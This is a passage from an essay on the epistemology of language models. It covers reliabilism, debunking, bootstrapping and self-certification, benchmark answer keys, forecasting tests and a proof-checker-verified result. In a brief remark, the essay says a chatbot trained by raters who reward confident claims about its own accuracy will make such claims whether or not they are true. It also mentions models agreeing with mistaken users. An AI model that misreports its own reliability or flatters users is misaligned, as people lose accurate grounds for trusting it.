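Choosing the domains after seeing the results also assumes the answer. Conee and Feldman compare this to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, which tells us nothing about horses if we decide what is suitable by looking at who won. They therefore require a principled rule for picking the type, one that gives sensible verdicts and does not bring in some other standard, such as the quality of the evidence, under the name of reliability. They think the prospects of finding such a rule are "worse than bleak".

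The philosopher James Beebe offers one method, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. You start with the broad procedure that produced the belief and divide it wherever, and only where, doing so changes how often the results are true. For a model recalling birthdays, you would separate people who appear in thousands of documents from people who appear in one, because accuracy differs between them, but you wouldn't separate people born in May from people born in June.

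This works better for models than for people, because researchers can ask a model a hundred thousand questions and measure which divisions matter, which nobody can do with Smith. The concern raised in the encyclopedia, that several different sets of conditions might satisfy the rule, also applies to models. Accuracy may depend on the language of the source, the wording of the question and the age of the fact, and different ways of combining these could give different accuracy figures for the botanist's date.

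In many human cases, ordinary language is enough to identify the process that produced a belief. In experiments that the encyclopedia reports, people who watched clips of characters reaching conclusions mostly chose the same verbs for what the characters had done, and they called a belief justified when they thought the process reliable. People also talk of models "remembering" and "guessing", but these words fit less well. A person who guesses usually knows it. A model may produce the botanist's real birthday and an invented one by the same computation, the only difference being how strongly the weights favour the date, and no clear line separates the strong cases from the weak.

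Giving up reliabilism wouldn't remove the difficulty. Bishop points out that it arises for anyone who trusts a belief because they know it came from a reliable method. A lawyer who relies on a chatbot because "it gets 90% of legal questions right" has already chosen a type, and a poor one if her question is about a regulation that almost no one has discussed.

She can improve it without a general solution. She can divide questions by features she can recognise before she knows whether the answer is right, such as the subject, how much people have written about it, and whether the model gives the same answer when she asks again. There is then no single fact about whether the model's belief is justified, since someone who knew more could divide the questions more finely. But this way of choosing is principled, and it doesn't depend on already knowing which answers are right. Someone must still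 have measured the model's accuracy on questions of that kind, which requires a source for the true answers.

### Reasons from outside the challenged beliefs

Some explanations of why a person believes something also give the person's reason for believing it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and is a reason for it. The same could be true when a model gives 1841 as a botanist's birth year because its training text did, but only if the text is a good guide to when botanists were born. A defender needs some reason to think it is, and the debunker will object if that reason is the model's own output.

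Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, explains what the debunker can fairly ask for. You believe that a wall is green. A sceptic tells you, without offering evidence, that all your senses might be deceiving you. An optometrist tells you that, according to your tests, you are probably blue-green colour-blind. Most people go on trusting their eyes despite the sceptic, and perhaps they are entitled to. But pointing at the wall and saying that it's obviously green would not answer the optometrist. Nor would saying "I may be colour-blind, but luckily I got this one right", unless you had an independent check, such as labelled colour cards.

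Both challenges appear in arguments about language models. The objection "It only predicts text, so it might be wrong about everything" resembles the sceptic's challenge, since it raises a possibility of error without showing that error is likely. Researchers have measured specific errors, such as inventing birthdays, repeating popular myths and agreeing with a mistaken user. These findings are more like the optometrist's tests, and they put the burden of proof on the defender, but only for the kinds of claims that models got wrong.

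Sharon Street sometimes asks for more. In passages that Vavova quotes, Street argues that we can't conclude our system of values is right, because a huge number of others are possible and we have no evidence for ours that doesn't beg the question. Vavova replies that this argument doesn't use evolution and applies equally to our other beliefs, because there are also a great many possible systems of those and we can't step outside all of our beliefs to check them. A demand this strong would undermine human beliefs as well as those of learned models.

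The philosopher William Alston argued the same about particular faculties, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains. To show that perception is reliable, you would collect a sample of perceptual beliefs and count how many were true, but checking them would itself require perception. The same problem arises for memory and reasoning. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid had mocked such attempts, comparing them to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. Alston thought that a circular argument could still justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable. But he admitted that this is little comfort, since if crystal balls are reliable, you could also show that by using a crystal ball to check their record.

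The reasonable course is to trust sources until there is evidence against them, and then to require an independent check on the claims that the evidence affects. If you had to know that a source was reliable before learning anything from it, you would have to learn that from some source whose reliability you already knew, and so on until you ran out of sources or went round in a circle.

Vavova makes a further point that a defender of models can use. Debunkers of morality say that evolution selected for survival and that moral truth is something different, but they can know that the two differ only if they know something about morality. If morality could be about anything at all, they would have no idea whether evolution led us away from the truth about it. Likewise, someone who complains that web text misleads models about the brain must know something about brains. They learned it from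 neurology, which is also in the training text. So both sides have to draw on human knowledge, and the defender may use any of it except the particular belief under challenge.

We can check a language model with eyes, instruments and archives that worked before it existed, so it isn't a basic faculty for us in the way perception is. A researcher who wanted to know how well a model recalls obscure birthdays could take 200 of its claims at random and compare them with parish registers. This would be laborious but not circular in any way that matters, because the registers don't depend on the model or on the websites it learned from.

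### When a source certifies itself

Jonathan Vogel invented the standard example of a bad reliability check in 2000, and Titelbaum retells it in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. The gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think that it is or that it isn't. One day she sees that it reads "full" and believes that the tank is full, so she concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion. She does the same with other readings for weeks, notes that the gauge has never been wrong, and infers that it is reliable.

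Each step seems to come from a reliable process, since Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her logic are all good. So reliabilism appears to imply that she has a justified belief that her gauge works, although she never looked in the tank. Vogel called this bootstrapping and took it as an objection to reliabilism.

According to Titelbaum, the problem is that Roxanne could not have found out that the gauge was bad, so he calls her procedure a no-lose investigation. Before starting, she has no justification for thinking the gauge reliable, and she knows that her procedure will never give her a reason to think it unreliable. But if the procedure confers justification, she also knows that if the gauge is reliable, she will end up justified in thinking so. Titelbaum argues that an investigation that can't count against a claim shouldn't be able to count in its favour. Checking the tank with a dipstick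 would avoid the problem, because its reading might not match the gauge's.

He also describes a king who hears that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The king therefore can't tell from the stories whether the rumor is true. Similarly, a chatbot whose raters like confident answers about its own accuracy will give such answers whether or not it is accurate.

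Most benchmarks aren't this bad, because their answer keys don't come from the model being tested. But they can still mislead when the people who wrote the key share mistakes with the people who wrote the training text. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and for 100 of them nearly everyone, including whoever wrote the key, believes the same wrong answer. A model that reproduces common opinion perfectly scores 100% but is right 90% of the time. A model that differs only in having worked out the truth on 50 of those 100 questions scores 95% and is right 95% of the time, so the test ranks the less accurate model higher.

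Such a test is still useful because it can show that a model doesn't know what most educated people think, and models do fail in this way. It fairly tests whether a model matches expert opinion and, where we have other grounds for trusting the experts, whether the model is right. It is a no-lose investigation only for the claim that common opinion is correct, because no result can count against that claim. An answer key based on primary sources or measurements can count against common opinion, and a model's score on it means more.

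Letting a model mark its own answers comes much closer to what Roxanne did. One explanation of her mistake, proposed by Jonathan Weisberg, fits this case well. The readings alone give her no evidence about whether the gauge is reliable, so if the odds were even before, they are even now. The readings together with the true fuel levels would raise the odds a lot, since they match. But Roxanne gets the levels from the readings and then treats them as further evidence. Likewise, when a model answers a hundred questions and then approves its own answers, the approvals only repeat the answers and add no evidence that the model is reliable.

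Models can also reason about their own reliability in words. If you ask one how far to trust it on obscure birthdays, it may advise caution because researchers have written that language models invent dates. This is probably good advice, and the reasoning isn't a no-lose investigation, because it can reach an unfavourable verdict. But it relies on other people's tests of earlier models. If the developers had fixed the fault after collecting the training text, the model would most likely give the same advice.

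Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives better evidence of whether it knows the answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which shows that it didn't know the date. But identical answers are as compatible with having learned a myth as with knowing the fact.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in the 1990s that people who believe in evolution and not in God face a similar problem. Natural selection favours useful behaviour, which a false belief can produce. His example is a man who wants to pet a tiger and believes that the best way to pet it is to run away. Plantinga concluded that the chance that evolution gave us reliable minds is low or impossible to estimate, and that anyone who accepts this has reason to doubt all their beliefs, including their belief in evolution. Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober replied that he hadn't shown that false beliefs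 of the right sort were available for selection to favour, and that theists can't refute a general scepticism without begging the question either. A model that learned from its training text that training doesn't select for truth would face a version of Plantinga's puzzle, because it would have reason to doubt that lesson too. The people examining the model don't face it, since they have other ways of finding things out.

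### Forecasts of events after the cutoff

A forecast of an event after a model's training text ends is an unusually clean check, because the outcome doesn't depend on what forecasters think and the forecast can turn out wrong.

In ForecastBench, an ongoing test that Ezra Karger and colleagues launched in 2024, people and models answer questions about events that haven't happened yet. At first, superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records, clearly beat the best model. In October 2025 the best model had an average squared error of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25. The model did roughly as well as someone who gives a favourite an 89% chance on every question and is right 89% of the time. The equivalent figure for superforecasters was 91%. These results are over a year old, so newer models may have caught up.

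Raw scores of this kind need a comparison, because some questions are easy. If the events in question happen only one time in twenty, a forecaster who says 5% to everything has an average squared error of 0.0475, which is lower than both figures above, without any insight into particular cases. The people and the models should therefore face comparable questions. Chance also makes calibration hard to judge from a small sample. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, anything from 72 to 88 of them could easily come true, so a hundred forecasts aren't enough to distinguish this forecaster from one whose 80% forecasts come true 75% of the time. With a thousand forecasts, the range narrows to about 77.5–82.5%.

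The tester also has to make sure that the model does the forecasting itself. Some models in the early rounds of ForecastBench received a human crowd's current forecast along with the question. A model that repeats the crowd's figure will do well, but only because the crowd forecast well. Search tools can also let a model copy other people's forecasts, and in a test on past events they can reveal the answer.

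When a model forecasts well on its own, something real other than the outcome must explain its success, since the outcome can't have caused the forecast. Facts about parties, prices and habits can cause both, as the Earth's rotation causes both past sunrises and the next one. Good forecasts therefore support the model's general picture of how such events come about. They support any single belief in that picture much less, because a forecaster can be wrong about many details and still be right about most elections.

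How far the support extends again depends on how you describe the process. A description as broad as "this model's claims about the world" would let a good forecasting record support the model's claim about the botanist's birthday, but there is little reason to accept it. Forecasting interest rates over six weeks doesn't test whether the model can recall a date that appears in one dictionary, so the birthday still has to be checked against parish registers.

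### Results that no training text contained

In 3-SAT, a famous problem in computer science, you have a list of conditions and must find out whether any choice of yes-or-no settings meets them all. Each condition involves three settings and is met if at least one of them is right. With n settings there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 settings. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method would need a running time of at least 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. Researchers had based many results on it.

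In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis by finding a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and the proof checker Lean verified the proof. Anthropic published its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that month that other researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

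This is strong evidence against the idea that a model can only repeat what people already believe. The training text could not have contained the refutation, and it included many papers that took the hypothesis as a working assumption. A model that simply followed that text would have wrongly given the hypothesis considerable credence, but a model combined with a checker refuted it.

The check was independent in the relevant sense, because common opinion doesn't affect which proofs Lean accepts. Using Lean does assume that logic is reliable, as Alston would point out, but so does everybody who objects. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the simpler proofs that researchers later found themselves gave them another way to check the result.

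The check vindicates the result and the method of having a model propose proofs and Lean reject the bad ones. It doesn't show that the model's own beliefs about mathematics are reliable. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 proofs, 30 of them are valid, and the checker accepts exactly those. Every proof the pair endorses is then valid, even though only 3% of the model's proposals are. If the model was confident in all 1,000, it was wrong about 970 of them. Similarly, a colour-blind person with a labelled set of Vavova's colour cards can sort paint correctly, but this shows nothing about their eyesight.

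That comparison somewhat understates the model's contribution. The cards account for nearly all the success in sorting the paint, but a proof checker only tests the proofs it is given. There are so many possible proofs of a few pages that random proposals would never include a valid proof of something interesting. So a hit rate of even 3% would mean that the model had learned a lot in training about what makes an argument work. The pair's success in discovery is therefore also evidence that the model's own guesses are far better than chance, though most of them may still be wrong.

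Judging the model's unaided mathematical claims requires knowing how often the checker accepts the model's claimed proofs, and whether it accepts them more often when the model is more confident. Announcements of famous results don't give this rate because they leave out failed attempts. Developers who train with proof checkers could compute it easily. A high rate would justify some trust in the model's unchecked claims, at least for problems like those in the sample.
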